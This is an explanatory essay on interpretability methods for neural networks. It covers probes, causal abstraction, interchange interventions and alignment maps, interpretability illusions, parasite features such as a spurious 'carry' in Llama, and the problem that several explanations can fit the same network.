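*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that a probe can find information in a network that is no use for the network's task. The networks were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. With one network design, a probe could still tell past from present in new sentences about 83% of the time, the same as for networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. In a separate comparison, probes scored only about 61% on networks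 that started with random word vectors, where guessing would score 50%. A network with pretrained vectors would therefore probably pass a test that compares how well it and random networks encode tense, even though tense was no use for its task.

The same could happen with addition. A model that estimates sums may represent digits more clearly as quantities than a random network does, which would make the carry easier for a probe to read. The carry probe would then pass the test on a model that never carries. Passing shows that the result didn't come only from the input and the network's design, but it doesn't show what the trained network does with the information.

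Failing the test doesn't settle that either. BERT might rely heavily on words like "dreadful" to judge a review, even though a random network passes those words on just as well.

A model can also give a wrong answer while containing the right one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which a probe on the last layer found the correct answer 73.9% of the time on questions the model had got wrong.

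To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to interfere with the network. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a method that removes a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations and measures how the network's predictions change. Removing anything may do some damage, so *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists two further checks: whether removing the same amount of random information does less harm, and whether putting the property back restores performance.

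Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a similar test on a probe for truth in Google's Gemma 2. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into features. They ranked the features in two lists, one by how heavily the probe weighted them and the other by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% to 27% of the statements, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list changed the answer for 6%, and removing random features changed it for 1%. Only 12 of the top 100 features on the probe's list were also in the top 100 on the other list.

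## When a network counts as carrying out an algorithm

If removing some features changes a network's answer, the network uses them, but this doesn't show what for. Claiming that the network "carries the one" goes further, because it implies that the network goes through steps corresponding to those of an algorithm, where later steps work on the results of earlier ones. A system could match the algorithm's answer on every input without going through corresponding steps.

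Psychologists have a task that shows the difference well. A child or an animal sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike in being same or different. Two circles beside two squares get a "yes", because both pairs match. A circle and a star beside a square and a moon also get a "yes", because neither pair matches. Two circles beside a square and a moon get a "no". Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that humans and chimpanzees have succeeded at this task, while pigeons and other primates have not. The obvious algorithm has three steps:

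1. Check whether the left pair matches.
2. Check whether the right pair matches.
3. Answer "yes" if both checks gave the same result.

Suppose each of the four objects is either 0 or 1, which gives 16 possible inputs. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that gets all 16 right in another way. Part D1 records whether the left pair matches. Part D2 computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies D2.

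A probe would find the result of step 1 in this circuit, since D1 holds it. But nothing depends on D1. If someone forces it to "different" when the left pair matches, the circuit still gives the same answer, whereas the same mistake in step 1 of the algorithm would reverse the answer.

### Matching interventions

Causal abstraction makes this comparison exact. A researcher can intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the resulting state into the algorithm's terms. Or they can translate the intervention first, make it on the algorithm, and run that instead. If both routes always lead to the same result, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In symbols:

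τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm, and Run(Lᵢ) is the full list of the network's values after an intervention i. The function τ translates the network's values into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Doing nothing counts as an intervention, so the formula also requires the network and the algorithm to match when nobody interferes.

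As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement of this kind doesn't show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, locates each variable by assigning it a group of neurons that doesn't overlap with any other variable's group.

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that meets the stricter condition for the same-or-different task. Its first layer has two neurons for each pair of numbers. One subtracts the second number from the first, the other subtracts the first from the second, and both replace negative results with zero. Both neurons therefore output 0 when the numbers match, and one outputs 1 and the other 0 when they differ.

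The next layer also has four neurons. If a is the total for the left pair and b the total for the right pair, these neurons compute a − b, b − a, a and b, again replacing negatives with zero. The output neuron multiplies the four results by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, adds them up, and replaces a negative sum with zero. An output of zero means "yes" and anything above zero means "no".

To test whether this network has a separate step for the right pair, we can run it on (1, 1, 0, 1) and on (1, 0, 1, 1), whose right pair is (1, 1). We then run it on (1, 1, 0, 1) again, but set the right pair's neurons to the values they had for (1, 0, 1, 1).

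| | Left pair's neurons | Right pair's neurons | Next layer | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | No |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | No |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) with the right pair's neurons swapped | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes |

The algorithm does the same. On (1, 1, 0, 1) it finds that the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so it answers "no". If we replace the result of step 2 with the one for (1, 1), both pairs count as matching and the answer becomes "yes". The swap combined "the left pair matches" from one run with "the right pair matches" from the other. It can't have worked by copying an answer from one run to the other, because both ordinary runs ended in "no".

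The match holds only for values that some input could produce. If we set both of the left pair's neurons to 1, a translation that checks only whether the two neurons are equal would label the pair as matching, but the network would treat the pair as different. No input can produce this state, since two numbers can't each be larger than the other. Interchange interventions avoid such states by taking every value from a real run.

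Trained networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report how often they do. The usual measure is interchange-intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (swaps after which network and algorithm give the same answer) / (swaps tried)

With 16 inputs, we can choose one input to run and one to take a value from in 256 ways. The network above scores 100% on these, whichever pair's neurons we swap. In the circuit with D1 and D2, swapping D1 never changes the answer, but the corresponding swap in the algorithm reverses it in half the cases. The circuit therefore scores 50%, no better than chance, even though it answers correctly on all 16 inputs.

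### Looking for variables that no neuron holds

A trained network may store several variables in the same neurons. Suppose two neurons have activations 5 and 1 in one run, and 2 and 2 in another. The network might store one variable in their sum and another in their difference. To swap only the sum, a researcher has to set the neurons to 4 and 0, which gives the sum from the second run (4) and keeps the difference from the first (also 4). Copying either neuron's activation from the second run would have changed both variables.

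An alignment map translates activations into variables, here two neurons into their sum and difference. A researcher applies the map to both runs, swaps the variable of interest, reverses the map to get ordinary activations, and runs the later layers on them. People rarely know the right map in advance, so distributed alignment search starts with a proposed algorithm and trains the map until swaps in the network have the same effects as swaps in the algorithm.

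Geiger and others used this method in 2024 on a network that had learned the same-or-different task from examples. They couldn't match groups of neurons to the steps of the obvious algorithm. But the algorithm fitted after they rotated a layer's activation space, a mild change that only mixes neurons by weighted sums.

This encouraged people who thought networks could learn such algorithms. It also means that whether a network counts as carrying out an algorithm can depend on which set of alignment maps we allow, and it isn't obvious how broad that set should be.

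### Rocks that run programs

Philosophers faced the same difficulty long before anyone trained an alignment map, when they asked what makes a physical object, such as a brain, carry out a computation. An early answer was that the object's physical states correspond to the states of the computation and follow one another in the right order.

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that a system can far too easily count as carrying out an algorithm. Suppose an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states, goes A, B, A, B. A rock sitting in the sun is in a slightly different physical state every second. If we call its states in seconds one and three "A" and its states in seconds two and four "B", the rock also goes A, B, A, B. Putnam concluded, in a passage quoted in *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013), that every ordinary open system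 goes through the steps of every automaton that has no input or output. John Searle similarly thought that for any program and any sufficiently complex object, the object runs the program under some description.

A natural explanation of the error is that the labels fit only what the rock happened to do. A real automaton would also have done something definite if it had started in B, but the labels don't specify what the rock would have done then. David Chalmers made the requirement stricter. He treats a computation's state as a list of separate components. Each component has to correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the parts have to affect one another as the components do. Geiger and colleagues see causal abstraction as a precise version of this idea.

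The reply answers the simple rock example. But according to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Putnam also argued that a mapping can cover even the full pattern of what would have happened otherwise, because people can define states however they like, including as long lists of alternatives joined by "or". Whether a causal requirement is strict enough therefore depends on how much freedom remains in choosing the mapping.

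### Any network, any algorithm

For neural networks the answer is now known. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if alignment maps can be as complicated as we like, any network matches any algorithm for the same task. The proof assumes that:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
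3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would lead to it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables one neuron and leave at least one spare in each layer.
5. The network gets the task right.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Nikolaou and colleagues proved something close to the second for language models of the standard design. The third can fail in theory, because some designs can't produce every answer, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models can produce every answer in practice. The fifth excludes networks that make mistakes.

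A sum illustrates how the proof works. Suppose a model adds by estimating and always gets the right answer. When it reads 27 + 64, its activations still determine which numbers it read. A complicated enough map can therefore recover the 27 and the 64, compute that 7 and 4 produce a carry, put a 1 in a slot labelled "carry", and keep everything else in the spare slots. A researcher then changes the carry to 0. When the map runs in reverse, it computes that an algorithm that carries would output 81, and it supplies activations that make the rest of the network output 81.

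The model would therefore pass every interchange test for carrying, even though it only estimates the answer, because the map does the carrying. A probe that adds the last digits itself creates a similar problem, but an intervention would reveal it. Here the map also controls what happens after the intervention, so intervening no longer reveals the problem.

A proof that such maps exist doesn't guarantee that anyone can find them, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find some. They compared three kinds of map. The first used groups of neurons unchanged, the second could rotate the space of activations, and the third, the most flexible, was a reversible neural network. They began with a small network that had learned the same-or-different task almost perfectly.

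With rotations, the obvious algorithm matched the network well in the early layers and much worse in the third. On its own, this suggests that the network had finished comparing the separate pairs by then. With the flexible maps, however, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The flexible maps also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover that network, because it can't do the task.

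Their next experiment used the Pythia language models and sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one inner variable to record whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, then answers with the name that hasn't been repeated. Of the models they tested, only those with at least 160 million weights had learned to give that name. Yet flexible maps matched the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect for models with random weights. A perfect match to a trained model would therefore be no better evidence that it carries out the algorithm than a perfect match to a random one.

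For one algorithm, every kind of map stayed at about 50%. This algorithm copies the first object of the same-or-different task into a variable and then computes the answer in a single step. The information seemed to be in the activations, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that their flexible map wasn't powerful enough. In practice, then, people may fail to find some of the maps that exist according to the theorem, but this limit depends on the map and its training and has little to do with what the network is doing.

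### Allowing only simple maps

An obvious response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which can only take weighted sums of activations. A weighted sum is too simple to carry out most algorithms by itself. Each neuron in a later layer also begins by taking a weighted sum, so the network can easily use a variable that is available in that form. In the experiment with the 410-million-weight Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after the model had been trained, and the quality of the match roughly tracked the model's success at the task. The most flexible maps matched well both before and throughout training.

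But networks don't have to store everything linearly. Csordás and others trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that a vector's direction encoded the symbol and its size encoded the symbol's position in the sequence. Someone who allowed only linear maps could wrongly conclude that such a network had no variable for position. Geiger and colleagues say no one has found nonlinear storage like this in a pretrained large language model, but most of the studies they cite looked only for linear variables and would have missed others.

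Linear maps aren't completely safe either. They sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they had learned some of the task themselves. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) also found linear maps that create a match by joining unrelated directions.

The dilemma in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* is that flexible maps will match a network to almost any algorithm, but simple maps may miss an algorithm the network does carry out. Sutter and colleagues feel that their results favour linear representations, but admit that they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. Assuming linear maps to test whether a network's variables are linear would also be circular.

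### Whether single neurons are good enough

The strictest maps leave neurons as they are and only group them. For years this seemed hopeless in language models because so many neurons each responded to unrelated things. Several findings from 2026 suggest that people gave up on neurons too early.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if we count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He calls this a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on what counts as one thing and how many weak activations we include. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what they contribute to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts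 at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

There is also causal evidence. Arora and colleagues found that about a hundred neurons are enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) blanked out the weakest 92% of one model's neuron activations on each run, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They still describe some neurons as having several unrelated roles.

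These results give a reason to try neuron-based maps beyond avoiding triviality. If an algorithm fits a network when the map only groups neurons, without transforming their activations, then very little of the algorithm's computation could be happening in the map. The fit is therefore much better evidence that the network carries out the algorithm than the same score from a flexible map.

But neuron-based maps should not be compulsory. A neuron's role need not correspond to a step in any algorithm people would propose. One neuron in Llama 3.1 promotes the word "John" when a text is about either John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, or the author of the fourth Gospel. It has the same effect on the output in both cases, but it is not a variable for who wrote the Gospel. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The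 variable may then correspond to a large group of neurons, and the same neurons may also belong to other groups. Constructive abstraction doesn't allow this overlap.

The number of neurons matters as well as how tidy each one is. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. An accurate list of that many neurons could still be very hard to turn into a short algorithm.

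Each layer of a language model adds its results to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers take as input. Alignment maps often work on this total rather than on the neurons that contribute to it, as in the experiments with Pythia. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack many features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in the neurons. If she is right, finding neurons that each match a single feature is no reason to expect the same of coordinates in the residual stream, and alignment maps there will still need to mix coordinates.

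The neuron findings support starting with the strictest map and loosening it only with reason. They don't show that a network lacks an algorithm whenever the strictest map fails. The network trained on the same-or-different task failed under that map but passed once the map allowed a rotation.

### Requiring real representations

Another way to rule out strange mappings is to require that the network's inner states represent something. If a model carries a one when adding, some state in it should represent that there is a one to carry. Geiger and colleagues require that the state contain information about what it represents, that the system use that information for the task, and that the state can be wrong.

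The neurons for the right pair in the hand-built network meet all three conditions. They show whether the pair matches, and the output depends on them. When we swapped in the values for (1, 1), they wrongly indicated that 0 and 1 matched, so the network gave the wrong answer.

These conditions rule out less than one might hope. An unrestricted map can easily satisfy the conditions about information and use, because its slot for the carry contains the right value and changing that value changes the answer. The remaining condition, that error be possible, is harder to apply. Suppose a model gets every sum right except 27 + 64, where it answers 81. It may be using the usual algorithm and have misrepresented the carry this once. Or it may be using an algorithm that carries on every sum except 27 + 64, which fits the model exactly, and in that case it misrepresented nothing.

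To say that the model made a mistake, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest two possible reasons to prefer it: it may predict more, or the larger system may treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it. Both are sensible, but neither comes from matching interventions. A philosopher could instead bring in an independent theory of what states represent, but then that theory would be the main thing ruling out strange mappings.

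### Predicting what happens next

Geiger and colleagues don't try to rule out the strange mappings. They accept that, under the theorem's assumptions, every network implements every algorithm if the maps are unrestricted, and they keep this as a minimal definition of implementation. They do so because the strange mappings do provide control. If we know the map, we can change one of the algorithm's variables, leave the others alone, and get exactly the answer the algorithm would give. Woodward holds that causal explanation is about what would happen under interventions, and on that view it is hard to say what these mappings lack.

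The circuit with D1 and D2 shows what they are accepting. It has no part for whether the right pair matches, but we can work this out because the right pair matches exactly when D1 and D2 agree. With this translation, the circuit implements the three-step algorithm after all. But to make the circuit behave as if the left pair matched, we have to set D1 to "same" and also rewire D2 to ignore the left pair and report only whether the right pair matches, which is more like building a different circuit than changing a value in this one.

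They agree that calling this the three-step algorithm would explain very little. People usually explain behaviour because they want to know about cases they haven't seen, or what a system will do after more training. Suppose a child has learned the task with shapes and faces, and then sees a pair of shapes beside two arrows, one pointing up and one down. If she uses the three-step algorithm, she only needs to recognise that the arrows differ, and can do the rest as before. We would have no reason to expect this of a child whose mind worked like the circuit, since she makes no separate judgement about the right-hand pair and so has no step in which to use the difference between the arrows.

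Prediction also gives a practical test. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle variations on a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two limits when the currency changes. In the Pythia experiments, the flexible maps did badly on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training. We should expect this if the maps had learned facts about particular names and the network had no general step for them to capture.

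Testing a map on held-out examples of the same kind as its training data is not enough. The flexible maps that did so well on random networks passed that test. Only inputs with new names exposed the problem. Nobody has a general rule for how different the test cases should be. A failure can also come from the map, because a map trained on too few names might miss a variable that the network uses.

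Prediction is also less decisive when the question is about a single output. Someone who asks why a model answered 91 can reasonably demand more, though Geiger and colleagues find it hard to imagine what more one could demand when explaining one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time. With unrestricted maps, the same model both carries and estimates on the same sum, and these accounts give conflicting reasons why it didn't answer 81. If both count as implementation, implementation in this minimal sense isn't enough to make an explanation genuine.

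Testing the model on new sums can help to choose between the accounts, because a map that itself does the carrying for two-digit numbers will probably fail on longer ones. But a model might really carry when it adds two-digit numbers and use a different method for five-digit ones. "It carried the one" would then still be the genuine explanation of the answer 91, though a poor guide to how the model handles longer sums.

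## Interventions that create the effect they seem to find

Requiring alignment maps to be simple makes it harder for a map to perform the computation itself. But an intervention can still push a network into a state it never reaches on its own, and the network may then give the expected answer through a mechanism it doesn't normally use.

### Waking a dormant neuron

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how an intervention can create the effect it seems to find, using a network small enough to work through by hand. The network has three hidden neurons and returns its input, a number x, unchanged. The first and third neurons copy x, and the second is always 0. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third.

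In normal operation, the output therefore varies only with the third neuron. Makelov and colleagues call the first neuron causally disconnected, because changing it never affects the output. They call the second dormant, because it never varies in normal operation but would affect the output if it were changed.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5. Patching the third neuron changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. We could instead patch only the sum of the first two neurons. The sum becomes 5 and their difference stays at 1, so the two neurons must be 3 and 2.

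| | First | Second | Third | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run on 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Run on 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Run on 1, third neuron patched | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Run on 1, sum of first two patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The information about x came from a neuron that the output ignores, and reached the output through one that normally does nothing. Yet judging by the output, the sum of the first two neurons looks just as much like where the network stores x.

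Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. They gave it sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. In one about Mary and John, John gives away some milk, and the next word should be "Mary". They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that stores which name comes first. They patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% means the preference is gone, and above that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

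| What the patch replaces | Neurons in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

(Nothing in the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so there they removed the part that the three attention units most responsible for the task can't read.)

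The three figures for the direction in the residual stream are similar, and Makelov and colleagues accept that direction as genuine. The direction in the layer's neurons loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and copying all of the neurons makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. Makelov and colleagues could also find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

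"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" also reports directions in a larger version of GPT-2 that could make the model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. These effects also disappeared when the disconnected part of each direction, which has no effect on the model's output, was removed. This may explain a puzzling result by Hase and others, who found that editing a layer's weights can change a fact even when the layer doesn't seem to store it.

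### Whether to call it an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call these cases interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label. Several of them had developed distributed alignment search, the method being criticized.

Their main objection is that removing the disconnected part can also make a genuine direction look spurious. In the three-neuron network, lowering the second neuron by 1 and raising the third by 2 leaves the output the same, so that combination is also disconnected, and the third neuron overlaps with it. Wu and colleagues find that if the overlap is removed, patching what remains changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5. The third neuron, which both sides agree is genuine, keeps only 20% of its effect.

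The same calculation for the other patch gives 2.6, so the patch that activates the dormant neuron keeps 40% of its effect and does better than the genuine one. Makelov and colleagues stretch what remains back to full length before patching. With that step, both patches keep their whole effect, although Wu and colleagues suggest that it would make the third neuron look even worse. Either way, the test can't pick out the genuine direction in this network. The test has more information to use in GPT-2, where a layer's neurons affect the rest of the model along hundreds of directions rather than one.

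Makelov and colleagues note that the labels "genuine" and "illusory" in their small network depend on the choice of axes. If we rotate the activation space, the supposedly illusory direction can take the role of the genuine one. But they argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as a layer's neurons and the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the evidence from real models. The patch that scored 46.7% changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. This seems too harsh, because several components usually contribute to an answer and, as Makelov and colleagues point out, three patches this strong would together be enough to change it. The criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Each direction in that experiment was trained on a single pair of facts, so it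 may only bring over the other answer.

If such effects turn out to be real, Wu and colleagues would call them "interesting evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". They have a point, because these patches do have these effects in GPT-2. But someone who asks why the model answered "Mary" wants to know what happened in the ordinary run. The figure of −8% is more relevant to that question, and it doesn't depend on how anyone splits a direction into parts. The layer might still represent the order of the names in two ways that cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues find this implausible, since they would expect to find such cancelling pairs in a great many layers.

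### How gender can seem to control a verb

An intervention can create a false effect even without a dormant neuron. Suppose a model's hidden state holds two numbers, one for the gender of a sentence's subject and one for whether the subject is plural. The model writes a plural verb if the second number is above 0 and a singular verb otherwise, so gender has no influence on the verb. "The man" is represented as (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" as (1, −0.5), so the model follows both with "is".

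Now we patch "the man" with "the woman" along the diagonal. We copy the sum of the two numbers from "the woman", which is 0.5, and keep the difference from "the man", which is −0.5. The patched state is (0, 0.5). The second number is now above 0, so the model writes "are".

| | Gender | Plural | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| The woman | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| The man, with the woman's sum | 0 | 0.5 | are |
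| The man, with the woman's difference | 0 | −1.5 | is |
| The man, with both | 1 | −0.5 | is |

The last two rows show why it would be wrong to conclude from the first three that gender controls the verb. Copying the sum raises the second number by 1, copying the difference lowers it by 1, and copying both leaves it unchanged. More generally, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the output in the opposite direction.

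In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues name cases like the gender example. An alignment map has found a parasite feature if it joins a direction that separates the inputs to a causally unrelated direction that steers the output, so that the first seems to control the second. The model may use both directions, since it needs the plural direction for its verbs and may use the gender direction to choose between "he" and "she".

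They also imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. The neuron can't affect anything, so the new model must behave exactly like the old one. Yet an alignment map can combine this neuron with the plural direction, and patching then makes gender seem to control the verb.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can create a parasite feature whenever three conditions hold:

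1. Pushing the state far enough along one direction reliably changes the output.
2. A different direction clearly separates the two kinds of input.
3. Inputs of the same kind lie close together along the separating direction, compared with how far they are from the point where the output changes. Otherwise a patch between two inputs of the same kind might change the output too.

None of these conditions requires the network to connect the two directions. Rotations can also create parasite features, but under stricter conditions, because a rotation can't amplify anything. If the values for gender were −0.4 and 0.4 instead of −1 and 1, the diagonal patch would raise the second number only from −0.5 to −0.1, and the verb would stay singular. A linear map could double that increase and make the verb plural.

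To see whether this happens in real models, they tried to make Pythia-1B follow the rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. All the subjects were singular, and the model normally gives them singular verbs. Their alignment map was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of only two dimensions. Patching with it shifted the model strongly between singular and plural verbs, even in sentences kept out of the training data. Rotations alone were less effective in this model, but worked about as well in GPT-2 Medium.

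They also made the topic of a short review control its sentiment. When they patched between reviews of food and reviews of entertainment, the target word, "positive" or "negative", became 37 times more likely on average relative to the other.

### A carry worth seven

People are unlikely to believe the gender rule for long, since the model writes "is" after "the woman" when there is no intervention. Carrying is more likely to mislead them, because it is a sensible way to add and gives the right answers. Sutter and colleagues therefore looked for a carry in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets about 99% of two-digit sums right. Results from an earlier benchmark had suggested that the model might use a carry, but researchers had failed to find one with rotations.

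The slightly more flexible map seemed to find the carry. Since 18 + 11 has no carry, patching its carry value into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Patches in layer 20 reliably produced this kind of change in sums that Sutter and colleagues had kept out of the training data. Many researchers would take this as good evidence that Llama carries when it adds.

The map uses only two dimensions, so Sutter and colleagues could plot the results on a plane. They moved sums to points across this plane and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but both groups lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. The answer rose or fell by 10 only when they moved a sum along the other diagonal. The plot for the gender rule looked much the same.

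They then drew the same picture for a rule that Pythia-1B does follow, that plural subjects take plural verbs. Singular subjects already lay in the region where the model writes singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region where it writes plural ones. Moving from one group to the other therefore changed the verb without using a second direction.

Sutter and colleagues also trained new maps to make the same patch change the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9, and every map worked at least 96.6% of the time. In ordinary addition a carry is worth 10, and no sensible account of how Llama adds would include a carry worth 7. If maps can be trained to connect the same information to any of these changes, a map's success with 10 is little evidence that the model itself connects that information to a change of 10.

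They also removed the two dimensions. Llama's accuracy on the sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1% on average. A carry occurs in 45% of two-digit sums, so a model that relied on this variable alone should have done far worse without it.

The small loss isn't decisive, however, because networks can compensate for missing parts. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), some parts of a model normally counteract an important part, and this opposition weakens when that part is removed.

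Llama may still compute the carry and, as Sutter and colleagues say, could store it in a nonlinear form that their map can't find. But the successful patch is little evidence that it does.

### Checking which route the effect took

Testing whether an intervention controls the output is still useful. If a network really uses a variable at a certain place, changing it there should change the output, unless another part of the network compensates. A failed patch is therefore evidence against an explanation, but the explanation still needs further checks if the patch succeeds.

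Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned patch with a patch that copies the whole state at the same place. Copying involves no training, so its effect can't come from training. In one example, a small Qwen model judged a film review containing the word "cherished". Patching a learned direction at that word in layer 10 had 86% of the effect of replacing the entire input, while copying the whole state there had about 10%, even in the most favourable setting they tried. Across six models, they found 4,630 places where copying the whole state had no clear effect. The learned direction had a clear effect at 4,300 of them, though most of these effects were small.

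They trace most of the excess to the usual training method for these directions, which rewards a larger effect without limit. When they instead trained the directions to match the effect of copying the whole state, most of the excess disappeared.

The comparison measures the size of an effect but can't identify its route. In the three-neuron network, the patch that activates the dormant neuron has exactly the same effect as copying everything. The direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine has a larger effect than copying the whole residual stream, 140.7% against 123.6%. The comparison also helps little with the carry, because copying the whole state from 18 + 11 would transfer much more information about that sum than the absence of a carry.

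Researchers can also check whether a patch leaves the network in a state that some real input could produce. The patched state in the gender example fails this check, since no subject there has a gender value of 0. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network in which a patch changes the decision by switching on a neuron that is silent for every normal input. When Grant, Han and colleagues moved the patched state back into the normal range, the patch no longer changed the decision.

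Grant and colleagues found that common kinds of patch often produce unnatural states in real models, though many of these may be harmless. Whether one is harmful depends on the claim being tested. If two unnatural changes cancel before they reach the next layer, they don't undermine a claim about what that layer receives, but they could mislead someone studying the individual connections. Grant and colleagues have no general method for separating harmful states from harmless ones. Even when a patch produces a natural state, it may do so by an unnatural route, because a parasite feature can move the network into a state that it normally reaches from quite different inputs.

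Even the definition of a parasite feature leaves room for judgement, because it requires the two directions to be causally independent, which Sutter and colleagues define only informally. They suggest two conditions that should generally be sufficient, though they don't think either is necessary. The directions should concern unrelated things in the training data, and moving along the separating direction should not affect where the steering direction changes the output.

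Gender and plural verbs clearly meet the first condition, but a carry and the tens digit of a sum don't, because arithmetic connects them. Whether Llama also connects them is in dispute, so the case against this carry variable rests mostly on the experiments. That case is strong because moving a sum from one group's position to the other's left the answer unchanged, though a backup elsewhere in the network could produce the same result.

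## Several explanations that pass the same tests

Better tests rule out more explanations, but several may still pass. Someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 10 can't work out what they are, so a statistician would say the numbers are not identifiable. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to neural networks, calling an explanation identifiable if only one candidate meets a fixed set of standards.

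Having several explanations is often harmless. They may answer different questions, as when one explanation of a loan refusal cites the applicant's income and another cites her district. They may also differ only in detail, so "It estimated the sum" doesn't conflict with a list of the neurons that made the estimate. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they answer the same question and simplify the network in the same way, yet disagree about which algorithm it runs or where. Disagreement about where is less serious, because a network could do the same computation in two places.

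### Every explanation of a very small network

Méloux and colleagues wanted to find out how many incompatible explanations a network can have, so they chose one small enough to search completely. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. An explanation had to state which logic gates, such as AND and OR, the network used to compute its answer, and which neurons acted as those gates.

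They first looked for circuits by running every possible subset of the neurons and connections as its own network. Of these subsets, 85 still computed exclusive-or perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, by deciding which of its activations count as 0 and which as 1. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

An invented network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Neurons A and B both start at 1. A adds the left input and subtracts the right, and B does the reverse. Later neurons add up the amounts by which A and B exceed 1.

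| Inputs | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

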